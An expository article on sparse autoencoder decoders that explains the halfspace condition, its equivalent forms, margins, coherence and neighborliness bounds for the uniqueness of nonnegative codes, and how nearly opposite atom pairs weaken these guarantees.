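# The halfspace condition on sparse autoencoder decoder directions, and what opposite feature pairs do to it

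## Sparse autoencoders and the halfspace condition

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activations of a larger one, usually a language model. Each activation is a long vector of numbers with no obvious meaning. The SAE rewrites it as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned set, in the hope that a person can interpret those directions one at a time. People read the weights as the amount of each direction in the activation, with most of them zero and none negative. Ruling out negative weights is sometimes enough to make them unique, but the strongest uniqueness theorems also require the halfspace condition, which says that all the directions lie strictly on one side of some hyperplane through the origin (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three).

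### What a sparse autoencoder computes

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a vector, called its embedding, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an output from the vector and adds it back in, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. It may have hundreds of dimensions in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one.

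Write x for the residual stream vector at one layer and one token, and d for its number of dimensions. An SAE encodes x as a vector f with n entries and then decodes f into an approximation of x:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x ≈ b + Wf = b + f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₙwₙ

The function σ keeps f nonnegative. In the simplest version, σ is a ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero, and a penalty during training pushes most entries of f to zero. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2025), the technical paper for a suite of SAEs on Google's Gemma 3 models, uses a variant that also zeroes every entry below a learned positive threshold. The vector f is the code, and its coordinates are the latents. The columns w₁, …, wₙ of the decoder matrix W are the atoms, or decoder directions. *Gemma Scope 2* keeps them at unit length throughout training, and they have unit length below unless otherwise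 noted. Every reconstruction starts from the constant vector b, the decoder bias.

These dictionaries are large. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations. The Gemma Scope 2 SAEs have roughly 16,000 to 1 million latents.

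Sparse autoencoders have many more atoms than dimensions because of the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more features (properties of the input, such as being written in French) than it has dimensions. A space of d dimensions has at most d mutually orthogonal directions, so some feature directions must overlap, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains. A readout along one direction also picks up any overlapping features present on the same input, so superposition works only because few features are present at once.

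There is some reason to expect crowding. Elhage and colleagues point out that a single MLP layer, the part of a transformer block made of ordinary neurons, typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. By layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the neurons that have written into the stream outnumber its dimensions a hundred to one. A dictionary of only d atoms could not list everything that such a stream might carry, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats having more than d atoms as essential if superposition is real. The algebra of the halfspace condition applies whether or not superposition is real, because it requires n to exceed d, and the SAE's builder chooses n.

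### Null vectors and the cone of the dictionary

An encoder returns one code for each x, but other nonnegative codes might give the same reconstruction. The code is unique if, for a given bias b, decoder matrix W and reconstruction, exactly one nonnegative f makes b + Wf equal to that reconstruction. In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), inference on a fresh activation is a problem of this kind, with a fixed dictionary and an unknown sparse code. If the code is unique, "latent 907 is off" is a fact about the reconstructed vector and the dictionary. Otherwise, the statement also depends on why the encoder returned this code instead of another, such as a preference for codes with few active latents.

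Two codes have the same reconstruction exactly when they differ by a vector v with Wv = 0. A nonzero v of this kind is called a null vector. There are many null vectors whenever atoms outnumber dimensions. For example, with 16,384 atoms in a 2,000-dimensional stream, the null space has at least 14,384 dimensions. If a code's entries could be negative as well as positive, no code would be unique in this case.

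Nonnegativity rules out most of these moves. Where f is zero, v can't be negative, because f + v would be negative there. Where f is positive, v can be negative if the step is small enough. So f is the only nonnegative code for its reconstruction exactly when every nonzero null vector has a negative entry among the latents that f leaves off. A sparse code leaves nearly all latents off, and a negative entry at any one of them rules out a null vector. Only null vectors with no negative entries can be added to every code.

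The cone of the dictionary is the set of all vectors Wf with f nonnegative, which are the sums of nonnegative multiples of atoms. An SAE's reconstructions all lie in this cone shifted by b. The cone may be a narrow wedge, or it may be the entire space, in which case requiring f to be nonnegative doesn't limit what the atoms can reconstruct.

### The condition and its equivalent forms

The halfspace condition says that some vector h has a strictly positive inner product with every atom. The hyperplane at right angles to h then has all the atoms on one side and none on the hyperplane itself. For a finite dictionary of nonzero atoms, four statements are equivalent:

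- Some vector h satisfies h·wᵢ > 0 for every i.
- The origin lies outside the convex hull of the atoms, that is, no weighted average of the atoms is zero.
- No nonzero null vector has all its entries nonnegative.
- The cone of the dictionary contains no full line through the origin.

Suppose there is an h with h·wᵢ > 0 for every i, and let v be nonnegative and nonzero. Then h·(Wv) is the sum of the terms vᵢ(h·wᵢ), none of which is negative and at least one of which is positive, so Wv cannot be zero. W therefore has no nonzero nonnegative null vector. Dividing such a vector by the sum of its entries would give weights under which the atoms average to zero, so having no such vector is equivalent to the origin lying outside the atoms' convex hull.

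Conversely, suppose the hull does not contain the origin, and let p be its point closest to the origin. Every point q of the hull satisfies p·q ≥ p·p, because otherwise a short step from p towards q would come closer to the origin. The atoms belong to the hull and p·p > 0, so h = p has a positive inner product with each atom. Wang, Xu and Tang (2010), in *A Unique "Nonnegative" Solution to an Underdetermined System*, give a similar proof that such an h exists exactly when the hull excludes the origin, using a hyperplane that separates the two.

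It remains to show that the cone contains a line exactly when there is a nonnegative null vector. If v is such a vector with v₁ > 0, then −w₁ = (v₂w₂ + … + vₙwₙ)/v₁, so the cone contains both w₁ and −w₁, and therefore the whole line through w₁. Conversely, if the cone contains u and −u for some nonzero u, with codes f and g, then f + g is a nonnegative null vector. Only this equivalence uses the assumption that atoms are nonzero, since a column of zeros would give a nonnegative null vector without adding a line.

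By the last argument, the condition fails exactly when the opposite of some atom is a nonnegative combination of the other atoms. The simplest case is a second atom pointing the opposite way. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) reports many pairs of nearly opposite atoms in trained SAEs.

The condition is older than sparse autoencoders and has other names. Elad, Zibulevsky and Bruckstein (2008) describe matrices with a row-span intersecting the positive orthant in *A Sparse and Non-Negative Solution of Ax=b is Necessarily Unique*. The row span of W is the set of all vectors hᵀW, and the positive orthant is the set of vectors with only positive entries. The two sets intersect exactly when some h has a positive inner product h·wᵢ with every wᵢ. Wang and colleagues write M⁺ for the class of matrices with this property.

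Slawski and Hein (2012), in *Non-negative least squares for high-dimensional linear models*, call this requirement condition (H). They introduce it for regression with nonnegative coefficients, as the minimum condition on the data matrix for the sign constraint to restrict anything. Nonnegativity alone guarantees no restriction, because appending a negated copy of every column to the matrix turns any ordinary regression into a nonnegative one.

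### Two dictionaries in the plane

Take three unit atoms in two dimensions:

w₁ = (0.8, 0.6), w₂ = (0, 1), w₃ = (−0.8, 0.6)

The vector h = (0, 1) has inner products 0.6, 1 and 0.6 with w₁, w₂ and w₃, so the halfspace condition holds. The cone is the wedge between w₁ and w₃, which opens upwards at an angle of about 106 degrees. Since w₁ + w₃ = (0, 1.2) = 1.2w₂, every null vector is a multiple of v = (1, −1.2, 1), which has mixed signs, as the halfspace condition requires.

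With zero bias, the point (1.6, 1.2) has only one code, (2, 0, 0). Adding a nonzero multiple s of v gives (2 + s, −1.2s, s), which isn't a valid code because its second entry is negative when s is positive and its third is negative when s is negative. But both (0, 1.2, 0) and (1, 0, 1) produce the point (0, 1.2), as does every weighted average of the two. So a dictionary can meet the halfspace condition and still leave some codes ambiguous. In this case, the condition does ensure that the possible codes form a bounded segment, with one active latent at one end and two at the other.

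Reversing the middle atom gives w₂ = (0, −1), with the other two unchanged. Now w₁ + 1.2w₂ + w₃ = 0, so the null vector (1, 1.2, 1) is positive in every entry and no h can exist. The point (1.6, 1.2) still has the code (2, 0, 0), but adding positive multiples of the null vector gives infinitely many other codes for it, such as (3, 1.2, 1) and (12, 12, 10). This works from any starting code, however sparse, so no point in the plane has a unique nonnegative code. No two of these atoms are opposite; their pairwise cosines are −0.6, −0.6 and −0.28.

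The cone of the altered dictionary is the whole plane. Slawski and Hein state the general result that the cone is the whole space if the condition fails, there are more atoms than dimensions, and the atoms are in general position (every set of d atoms is linearly independent). When the atoms are in general position, any nonzero null vector of the dictionary has at least d + 1 nonzero entries. If the null vector is nonnegative, the cone contains both the atom for each nonzero entry and that atom's opposite. It therefore contains every linear combination of these atoms, and any d of them span the space. Every activation then has an exact nonnegative code, though usually one that is far from sparse.

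### The margin

A dictionary can satisfy the halfspace condition only barely. Slawski and Hein measure how strongly the condition holds with a number, here called the margin. It is the largest t for which some vector h of length at most one satisfies h·wᵢ ≥ t for every atom wᵢ. When the condition holds, the margin is positive and the best h has length one. When it fails, the margin is zero rather than negative, because h = 0 is allowed.

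Convex duality turns this search for a direction into a search for weights:

margin² = the minimum of λᵀWᵀWλ over all λ with λᵢ ≥ 0 and λ₁ + … + λₙ = 1

The expression λᵀWᵀWλ is the squared length of the weighted average Wλ, so the margin is the distance from the origin to the convex hull of the atoms. The margin can't exceed this distance because, for any admissible h and any weights λ, the smallest of the numbers h·wᵢ is at most their weighted average h·(Wλ), which is at most the length of Wλ. The bound is attainable because the hull's closest point to the origin, p, has an inner product of at least |p| with every atom when scaled to length one.

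In the planar dictionary that meets the condition, the weights (½, 0, ½) give the average (0, 0.6), which has length 0.6, and h = (0, 1) has an inner product of at least 0.6 with every atom. The two bounds are therefore equal, and the margin is 0.6. In the altered dictionary, the weights (0.3125, 0.375, 0.3125) give an average of zero, so the margin is zero.

For unit atoms, the entries of WᵀW are the cosines between pairs of atoms, so the margin depends only on those cosines. In high dimensions, the margin is likely to be small even for a well-behaved dictionary. Slawski and Hein compute that n mutually orthogonal atoms have a margin of 1/√n, which is 0.01 for 10,000 atoms, even though no two of these atoms are close to opposite and every code over them is unique. A small margin does, however, weaken the guarantees that Slawski and Hein can give when the data are noisy.

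Weighting the atoms equally shows that the margin is at most the length of the average atom. Expanding the square of that length gives an average pairwise cosine of at least about t² for a very large dictionary with margin t. For a margin of 0.1, this is only 0.01, so the near-orthogonality expected under superposition does not by itself rule out the halfspace condition. The condition could hold if the atoms lean slightly in a common direction, provided that no atom, and no balanced group of atoms, leans the other way.

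### What leaves the condition unchanged

Rescaling atoms by positive factors does not change whether the condition holds. If cᵢ is positive, then h·(cᵢwᵢ) has the same sign as h·wᵢ, so the same h still works. This is useful because SAE builders treat lengths differently. McDougall and colleagues renormalise the columns after every update, whereas Templeton and colleagues let the lengths vary and, in the sparsity penalty, multiply each latent's activation by the length of its column. A longer column with a proportionally smaller activation gives the same reconstruction, so the data don't determine the lengths. The choice of convention doesn't affect whether the condition holds, but it can change the margin, which is why the margin is computed on unit atoms. Multiplying an atom by a negative number can change whether the condition holds, as the reversal of w₂ showed.

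The other harmless change is to apply an invertible linear map A to the whole space. This sends each atom wᵢ to Awᵢ, and the vector (A⁻¹)ᵀh has the same inner products with the new atoms as h had with the old ones. Null vectors also stay the same, since AWv = 0 exactly when Wv = 0. Elhage and colleagues note that the residual stream has no privileged basis, so one can rotate it, together with all the matrices that read from it and write to it, without changing what the model does. Neither such a rotation nor stretching some axes more than others affects whether the halfspace condition holds, but only the rotation is sure to preserve the margin. This invariance applies to a fixed set of atoms, and an SAE trained from scratch on stretched activations may well learn different ones.

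Whether a given W satisfies the condition does not depend on the bias b, although the choice of bias during training can influence which atoms the SAE learns.

Removing atoms from a dictionary that meets the condition leaves one that still meets it, with a margin at least as large, because the same h works for the remaining atoms. Adding atoms cannot increase the margin, and a single new atom may reduce it to zero. For large SAEs, it therefore matters which atoms are counted. In the largest dictionary of Templeton and colleagues, about 65% of the latents were dead, meaning they never activated over a sample of 10 million tokens. Dead latents still have columns in W, so the full matrix could fail the condition even if the atoms in use satisfy it.

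## What the condition guarantees about a nonnegative code

No nonnegative code is unique over a dictionary that fails the halfspace condition. If the dictionary meets the condition, the all-zero code is unique, and whether any other code is unique depends on which latents are active and where their atoms lie relative to the rest. Even a code that is unique for an exact reconstruction can change a lot when noise slightly changes the activation. Below, y is a reconstruction minus the decoder bias, so y = Wf.

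### One unique code implies the condition

Wang and colleagues prove that a dictionary meets the halfspace condition if at least one nonnegative code is the only one that produces its reconstruction. If the condition fails, the dictionary maps some nonzero, nonnegative vector to zero. Adding positive multiples of that vector to any nonnegative code gives infinitely many others with the same reconstruction, as in the altered planar dictionary.

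Conversely, the condition makes at least one code unique, because f = 0 is then the only nonnegative solution of Wf = 0. An SAE whose dictionary meets the condition can therefore reconstruct the decoder bias b only with every latent off. If the condition fails, some nonzero nonnegative code also reconstructs b, and so does any positive multiple of that code.

### Every code for a point has the same weighted sum

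Suppose the condition holds for some h, and write βᵢ for h·wᵢ, which is positive for every atom. Taking the inner product of h with both sides of y = Wf gives

β₁f₁ + β₂f₂ + … + βₙfₙ = h·y

The right-hand side depends only on y, so all nonnegative codes for y have the same weighted sum. Raising one latent therefore always means lowering another.

Replacing each wᵢ with uᵢ = wᵢ/βᵢ and each fᵢ with gᵢ = βᵢfᵢ absorbs these weights into the atoms. The reconstruction stays the same, every uᵢ lies on the hyperplane h·x = 1, and the new coefficients sum to h·y. Since each gᵢ is zero exactly when fᵢ is, f is unique over the old atoms exactly when g is unique over the new ones.

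This links uniqueness to ℓ1 minimisation, a common method for finding a sparse solution of a linear system by choosing the one whose coefficients have the smallest sum of absolute values. Many theorems give conditions under which that solution is unique. After the rescaling, all the nonnegative codes for y tie for the smallest sum, so if a theorem shows that one of them is the unique minimum, y has no other nonnegative code.

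*On the Uniqueness of Nonnegative Sparse Solutions to Underdetermined Systems of Equations* (Bruckstein, Elad and Zibulevsky, 2008) shows that if a dictionary meets the halfspace condition and y has a sufficiently sparse nonnegative code, then y has no other nonnegative code. How sparse the code must be depends on the dictionary's coherence, a measure of how closely any two atoms align.

### The coherence bound

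The coherence μ is the largest absolute cosine between two different atoms. Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009), in *Sparse Modeling of Signals and Images*, prove the standard result for coefficients of either sign. When the atoms have unit length, a solution with fewer than ½(1 + 1/μ) nonzero entries is the sparsest solution and the only one with the smallest sum of absolute values.

The proof uses the fact that when the coherence μ is low, the null vectors of W must be spread over many entries. If Wv = 0, taking the inner product with wᵢ gives vᵢ as minus the sum of (wᵢ·wⱼ)vⱼ over all other j. Hence |vᵢ| is at most μ times the total absolute size of the other entries, so no entry can account for more than a share μ/(1 + μ) of the total absolute size of v. Now let v be the difference between two solutions. Moving from the first to the second without increasing the absolute sum requires at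 least half of v's absolute size to be on entries that were nonzero in the first, which is impossible if there are fewer than ½(1 + 1/μ) of them.

The rescaled atoms have unequal lengths, so this theorem does not apply to them directly. It concerns the plain sum of the fᵢ, whereas the sum that all codes share has weights βᵢ. The two are proportional only when h makes the same angle with every atom. A short count covers the general case. Let κ be the ratio of the largest βᵢ to the smallest. Any null vector satisfies β₁v₁ + … + βₙvₙ = 0, so its negative entries hold at least a share 1/(1 + κ) of its total size. Since each entry holds at most μ/(1 + μ), there must be at least (1 + 1/μ)/(1 + κ) negative entries. But a move from one nonnegative code to another can lower only the latents that are active. It follows that a nonnegative code is unique if it has fewer than

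(1 + 1/μ)/(1 + κ)

active latents. When κ = 1, this is the standard ½(1 + 1/μ).

At the scale of an SAE, the bound covers few codes. Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad give a lower limit on coherence μ of √((n − d)/(d(n − 1))) for n atoms in d dimensions. With 16,384 atoms in 2,000 dimensions, the limit is about 0.021, so even with the best possible arrangement of atoms, the bound would cover only codes with up to 24 active latents. This number grows no faster than about √d/2, so covering 300 active latents would take roughly 360,000 dimensions. Because μ is a maximum over all pairs, a single pair of atoms with an absolute cosine of 1/3 or more reduces the guarantee to codes with one active latent.

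But coherence is pessimistic. Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad generated a random 100 × 200 Gaussian matrix with a coherence of 0.424, for which the theorem covers only solutions with one nonzero entry. In their simulations, both ℓ1 minimisation and a greedy algorithm recovered the sparsest solution even when it had up to 26 nonzero entries. Falling outside the coherence bound is therefore weak evidence that a code is ambiguous.

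*On the Uniqueness of Nonnegative Sparse Solutions to Underdetermined Systems of Equations* includes a conditioning stage that can sometimes improve the bound without changing the problem. This stage applies an invertible linear map to the activation space, which preserves the dictionary's null vectors but can change the cosines between atoms. Suppose every atom has inner product 0.3 with a unit vector h, and the parts of the atoms perpendicular to h have absolute cosines of at most 0.05 with one another. The coherence can then be as high as 0.09 + 0.91 × 0.05, or about 0.136, which guarantees uniqueness for codes with up to four active latents. Compressing the space along h brings the coherence as close to 0.05 as desired, which extends the guarantee to codes with up to ten.

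### Exact tests for uniqueness

Every code with at most k active latents is unique if and only if every nonzero null vector has at least k + 1 negative entries. Since −v is a null vector whenever v is, every such vector must then have at least k + 1 positive entries too. Wang and colleagues state the criterion in this form and attribute it to earlier work.

Every nonnegative code with at most k active latents is the only nonnegative code with its reconstruction if and only if every nonzero null vector of the decoder has more than k negative entries. To see that this criterion is necessary, suppose a nonzero null vector v has at most k negative entries. Let f be the code that has the absolute values of those entries in the same positions and zeros elsewhere. Then f has at most k active latents, and f + v is a different nonnegative code with the same reconstruction. To see that the criterion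 is sufficient, suppose a nonnegative code f with at most k active latents has the same reconstruction as a different nonnegative code g. The null vector g − f can be negative only where f is active, so it has at most k negative entries, which violates the criterion. When k = 0, every nonzero null vector must have a negative entry, and also a positive one because its negative is a null vector too. This is the halfspace condition.

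A weaker requirement is enough for the smallest-sum code to be unique. *Sparse Recovery of Positive Signals with Minimal Expansion* (2009) gives one, which is essentially that when a null vector has at most k negative entries, its positive entries must have a larger total magnitude than its negative ones. After the decoder directions are rescaled onto the hyperplane h·x = 1, the entries of every null vector sum to zero, so the two totals are always equal. The requirement can then hold only if there are no such null vectors, so the two criteria coincide.

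A particular code can be unique even if others of the same size are not. A code f is unique exactly when its active atoms are linearly independent and some hyperplane through the origin contains all of them, with every inactive atom strictly on the same side. For sufficiency, let q be a vector with q·wᵢ = 0 for the active atoms and q·wᵢ > 0 for the inactive ones. Then q·y = 0, so no nonnegative code for y can put weight on an inactive atom. Since the active atoms are linearly independent, f is the only such code. The zero code has no active atoms, so for it this criterion is the halfspace condition.

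The test is also necessary, by a theorem that *Equivalence and Strong Equivalence between Sparsest and Least ℓ1-Norm Nonnegative Solutions* (Zhao, 2012) proves using linear programming duality. A nonnegative code has the unique smallest sum exactly when it meets two requirements. Some vector z must have inner product 1 with every active atom and less than 1 with every other, and the active atoms, each extended by a coordinate equal to 1, must be linearly independent. If f is unique, the halfspace condition holds, so the atoms can be rescaled to make f a smallest-sum code. Setting q = h − z then gives the required hyperplane. One linear program is enough to find such a z or show that none exists.

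When there are more atoms than dimensions, the hyperplane test also implies that a unique code has at most d − 1 active latents, since no hyperplane through the origin contains more than d − 1 independent atoms. The reconstruction from a unique code lies on the boundary of the cone (shifted by b), because q·y = 0 while q has a nonnegative inner product with every point of the cone. Any reconstruction in the cone's interior therefore has more than one code, so a small error can make a code non-unique by pushing its reconstruction from the boundary into the interior.

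### Neighborly polytopes

David Donoho and Jared Tanner studied sparse nonnegative codes through the geometry of polytopes, which generalise polygons to any number of dimensions. A polytope is k-neighborly if every set of k corners is the set of corners of a face. A triangle is 2-neighborly because an edge joins every pair of its corners, but a square isn't because no edge joins its opposite corners.

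Wang and colleagues say that all codes with at most k active latents are unique exactly when the convex hull of the atoms has n corners and is k-neighborly. Two small examples contradict this if the atoms are left unchanged. One is the altered planar dictionary, whose atoms (0.8, 0.6), (0, −1) and (−0.8, 0.6) form a triangle around the origin. The triangle has three corners and is 2-neighborly, but no code over these atoms is unique.

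The second example meets the halfspace condition. The unit vectors at 0, 45 and 90 degrees also form a triangle, but the middle one is 0.707 times the sum of the other two. The code (0, 1, 0) therefore gives the same reconstruction as another nonnegative code, (0.707, 0, 0.707), even though it has only one active latent.

Rescaling the atoms onto the hyperplane h·x = 1 fixes both problems. For the triangle around the origin, no suitable h exists, so the rescaling is impossible. For the other three atoms, h = (1, 1) gives the points (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1). The second point lies on the segment between the other two, so the hull has two corners instead of three. After rescaling, the statement is correct whenever there are more than k atoms. A set of k corners forms a face exactly when some hyperplane through the origin contains those atoms and has all the others strictly on one side. If every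 set of k corners forms a face, the atoms in each set are also independent, so every code with k active latents passes the hyperplane test.

Donoho and Tanner's own term is *outwardly* neighborly. Kueng and Jung (2016), in *Robust Nonnegative Sparse Recovery and the Nullspace Property of 0/1 Measurements*, explain that it refers to the polytope obtained by adding the origin to the hull. As Zhao describes it, the property guarantees that a sparse nonnegative code has the unique smallest sum and is the unique sparsest one. This is weaker than guaranteeing that it is the only nonnegative code. In the 45-degree example, the code (0, 1, 0) has a sum of 1, and the other nonnegative codes with the same reconstruction have larger sums, up to about 1.41. Exact reconstruction therefore doesn't determine the code unless we also minimize the sum.

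### How many active latents the dimension allows

The 45-degree example is no accident of the chosen angles. Wang and colleagues prove that if atoms outnumber dimensions and every code with at most k active latents is unique, then

d ≥ 2k + 1

The sign criterion gives a quick proof. Any d + 1 atoms in d dimensions are linearly dependent, so there is a null vector with at most d + 1 nonzero entries. By the criterion, it must have at least k + 1 positive and k + 1 negative entries, so 2k + 2 ≤ d + 1. In the plane, k must therefore be 0. Of any three directions strictly on one side of a line, one lies between the other two or coincides with one of them, so a nonnegative combination of the other two reproduces it and its one-atom code is not unique.

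In 2,000 dimensions, the same inequality allows k up to 999. Codes with a few hundred active latents are well below this limit, so the dimension of the residual stream does not rule out uniqueness. Any obstacle to uniqueness would come from how the atoms are arranged.

Some arrangements reach the limit. Kueng and Jung credit Jean-Jacques Fuchs with a proof for Vandermonde matrices, whose columns have the form (1, t, t², …, t^(d−1)) for different values of t. The first coordinate is always 1, so these columns meet the halfspace condition with h = (1, 0, …, 0). Let d = 2k + 1, and suppose a nonzero null vector v has at most k negative entries. The product of the factors (t − tᵢ)², one for each negative entry vᵢ, is a polynomial p of degree at most d − 1. Since Wv = 0, the sum of vᵢp(tᵢ) over all columns is zero. But p(tᵢ) is zero wherever vᵢ is negative and positive wherever vᵢ is positive,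 so the sum is also positive. This contradiction shows that every nonzero null vector has at least k + 1 negative entries.

The argument works for any number of atoms, even millions packed so closely that neighbours are almost parallel. Every code with at most k active latents is still unique, although the coherence is close to 1 and the coherence bound guarantees uniqueness only for codes with a single active latent. Such a dictionary would work poorly in practice, because two neighbouring atoms give almost the same reconstruction and a tiny error could replace one with the other.

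Wang and colleagues show that less artificial dictionaries can also have many unique codes. They take a random matrix of zeros and ones and add a row of ones, which guarantees the halfspace condition. For any fixed ratio of dimensions to atoms, there is a positive constant γ such that, with overwhelming probability as the matrix grows, every code with fewer than about γn active latents is unique. The coherence argument guarantees uniqueness only up to the order of √n active latents. These results are encouraging for measurement problems such as inferring network traffic, where the matrix naturally has no negative entries. An SAE decoder can have negative entries, and nothing in its architecture supplies the common direction that the row of ones provides.

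### What noise does to a unique code

An SAE's reconstruction only approximates the activation, so it matters whether a small change in the input leaves the code nearly the same.

Slawski and Hein study this for nonnegative least squares, which chooses the nonnegative f that minimises ‖x − b − Wf‖², with no penalty on the number or size of the active latents. An SAE encoder doesn't solve this problem, since it computes its code in a single pass. The results therefore describe how well the dictionary determines a code, not how a particular encoder behaves.

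Their first example is a set of n orthonormal atoms, where every code is unique but the margin is only 1/√n. Suppose x − b is pure Gaussian noise, so that the correct code is zero. Nonnegative least squares sets each latent to wᵢ·(x − b) when this is positive and to zero otherwise. About half of the latents are therefore active, and the reconstruction fits a fraction n/(2d) of the noise energy on average. With 2,000 atoms in 2,000 dimensions, about 1,000 latents would be active and would fit about half of the noise energy. So neither the halfspace condition nor orthogonality, which is much stronger, prevents overfitting.

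### What a solid margin adds

A margin t that does not shrink as the dictionary grows changes this. Let h be the unit vector that attains the margin. Each βᵢ is then at least t, so

t(f₁ + … + fₙ) ≤ h·y ≤ ‖y‖

and the sum of the code is at most ‖y‖/t. With unit atoms, the sum is also at least ‖y‖, by the triangle inequality. All nonnegative codes for y therefore have sums between ‖y‖ and ‖y‖/t. In the planar dictionary with margin 0.6, the point (0, 1.2) has the codes (0, 1.2, 0) and (1, 0, 1), whose sums are 1.2 and 2. These are exactly the two limits. The least-squares code for an activation x obeys the upper limit with ‖x − b‖ in place of ‖y‖, because projecting a vector onto a cone never makes it longer.

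Slawski and Hein (2011) had earlier used an inequality of this kind to define a self-regularizing design, in which ‖Wf‖² is at least a positive constant times (f₁ + … + fₙ)² for every nonnegative f. For unit atoms, the best constant is t². The design is called self-regularizing because the dictionary itself acts as a penalty on the sum of the code. Each unit of the sum moves the reconstruction at least t along h. Random noise is spread over all d dimensions and has only a small component along any one of them, so least squares cannot use many latents to fit the noise without overshooting along h. Slawski and Hein formalise this by splitting the least-squares objective for pure noise into a fitting term and t²(f₁ + … + fₙ)², plus a small random remainder.

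An explicit penalty on the sum of the code works in a similar way. Foucart and Koslicki, in *Sparse Recovery by means of Nonnegative Least Squares*, use an ordinary nonnegative least-squares solver in place of ℓ1 minimisation. As Kueng and Jung explain, Foucart's method minimises the squared sum of the code plus λ² times the squared error. This is the same as nonnegative least squares with atoms λwᵢ, each given an extra coordinate equal to 1, and a target whose extra coordinate is zero. The extended atoms meet the halfspace condition even if the original atoms do not, because they all have a positive component along the extra coordinate. A dictionary with a solid margin already has a direction along which every atom has a positive component.

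Slawski and Hein also prove an error bound. Suppose the noiseless target is exactly a nonnegative combination of atoms, scaled to length √d, with coefficients that add up to S. Let the noise have scale σ in each coordinate. For any M ≥ 0, with probability at least 1 − 2n^(−M²), the mean squared error of the least-squares fit is at most

(6S/t²)(1 + M)σ√(2 log n / d) + (16/t²)(1 + M)²σ² (log n)/d

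This has the same order as a well-known bound for the lasso, which is least squares with a penalty on the sum of absolute coefficients. The lasso bound has better constants and needs no condition on the atoms, but the lasso requires choosing the strength of the penalty, while nonnegative least squares has no parameter to tune.

For a dictionary of 16,384 atoms in 2,000 dimensions, the constants make the bound hard to use. Projection onto a cone never increases distances, so the mean squared error is at most the average squared noise, about σ². With M = 1, the second term of the bound alone is below σ² only if the margin is above about 0.56. A margin that large requires an average cosine between atoms of at least about 0.31, far from the near-orthogonality that superposition calls for. With a margin of 0.1, the second term is about 31σ². The theorem describes how the error scales when the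 margin stays fixed and d grows much faster than log n, but for a dictionary of this size with a modest margin, it guarantees nothing beyond the σ² bound.

A small error in the reconstruction still doesn't guarantee a small error in the code. Kueng and Jung obtain that guarantee by adding a second assumption, the robust null space property. It requires that, for every vector v and every set of at most k latents,

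‖v_S‖₂ ≤ (ρ/√k)‖v_R‖₁ + τ‖Wv‖₂

where v_S is the part of v on those latents, v_R is the rest, ‖·‖₂ is length and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. The constants satisfy 0 < ρ < 1 and τ > 0. Roughly, a vector concentrated on a few latents must have a visible effect on the reconstruction.

Their theorem also requires the halfspace condition, with an h for which κρ < 1, where κ is again the ratio of the largest βᵢ to the smallest. If the true code f has at most k active latents and the noise is e, then the least-squares code g satisfies

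‖f − g‖₂ ≤ 2D(‖h‖₂ + τ)‖e‖₂

Here D is (3 + κρ)/(1 − κρ) times the larger of κ and 1/β_min, where β_min is the smallest βᵢ. If f has more than k active latents, the bound gains a term proportional to the sum of the entries beyond the k largest. The bound holds for any kind of noise, even if its size isn't known in advance.

For any two nonnegative codes f and g, the weighted sums differ by h·W(f − g), which is at most ‖h‖₂ times the distance between the reconstructions. Without noise, this distance is zero and the sums are equal. With noise, the sums can still differ only slightly, which is enough for the proof to work without the sparsity penalty that other methods need.

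The margin t affects this bound through κ and through the length of h. For unit atoms and the h that attains the margin, κ is at most 1/t, so a margin of 0.1 allows any ρ below 0.1. If h is rescaled so that its smallest inner product with an atom is 1, its length is 1/t. For n orthonormal atoms, κ can be 1, the best possible value, but this length is √n, and the error bound grows with it.

The halfspace condition does not guarantee the null space property, however large its margin. Suppose two atoms have a cosine of 0.95, and let v be 1 at one of their latents, −1 at the other and 0 elsewhere. For k of at least 2, the property requires τ to be at least about 4.5, because v has length 1.41 while Wv has length only 0.32. Nearly parallel atoms don't violate the halfspace condition, but noise can move weight from one of their latents to the other.

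## How opposite and balanced directions break the condition

The margin is the distance from the origin to the convex hull of the atoms, so it can't exceed the length of any weighted average of atoms. If two atoms are exactly opposite, they average to zero and the condition fails. If they are nearly opposite, their average is short, which limits the margin, but the condition can still hold. A larger group can also average to zero, and so break the condition, even when no two of its atoms are close to opposite.

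### One exact pair

Suppose w₂ = −w₁. Then h·w₂ = −h·w₁ for every h, so no h has a positive inner product with both atoms. The null vector has a 1 at each of the two latents and a 0 everywhere else. Both latents can therefore rise by the same amount without changing the reconstruction, which determines only the difference f₁ − f₂. If one latent stood for formal writing and the other for informal writing, the reconstruction could be the same for a text that was strongly both and a text that was neither.

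A single pair of exactly opposite atoms makes the condition fail, whatever the other atoms in the dictionary are, and then no code over the dictionary is unique. But two separately trained atoms will hardly ever be exact negatives of each other in thousands of coordinates. The pairs that Sun and colleagues report in trained SAEs are only nearly opposite, and they have a different effect.

### Nearly opposite pairs

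Let ρ be the cosine between two unit atoms. The midpoint between them has squared length (1 + 1 + 2ρ)/4, so

margin ≤ √((1 + ρ)/2)

With only two atoms, the margin equals this limit, because the direction halfway between them has this inner product with both. Adding other atoms can lower the margin but cannot raise it.

| Cosine of the pair | Angle between the atoms | Largest possible margin |
|---|---|---|
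| −0.5 | 120.0° | 0.500 |
| −0.9 | 154.2° | 0.224 |
| −0.99 | 171.9° | 0.071 |
| −0.999 | 177.4° | 0.022 |
| −1 | 180.0° | 0 |

The limit reaches zero only at a cosine of exactly −1. A dictionary containing a pair with a cosine of −0.99 can therefore still satisfy the halfspace condition, but the pair weakens the guarantees that depend on the margin. For a dictionary with margin t, the entries of any code for a point y sum to between ‖y‖ and ‖y‖/t. With such a pair, the upper bound is at least 14 times the lower bound.

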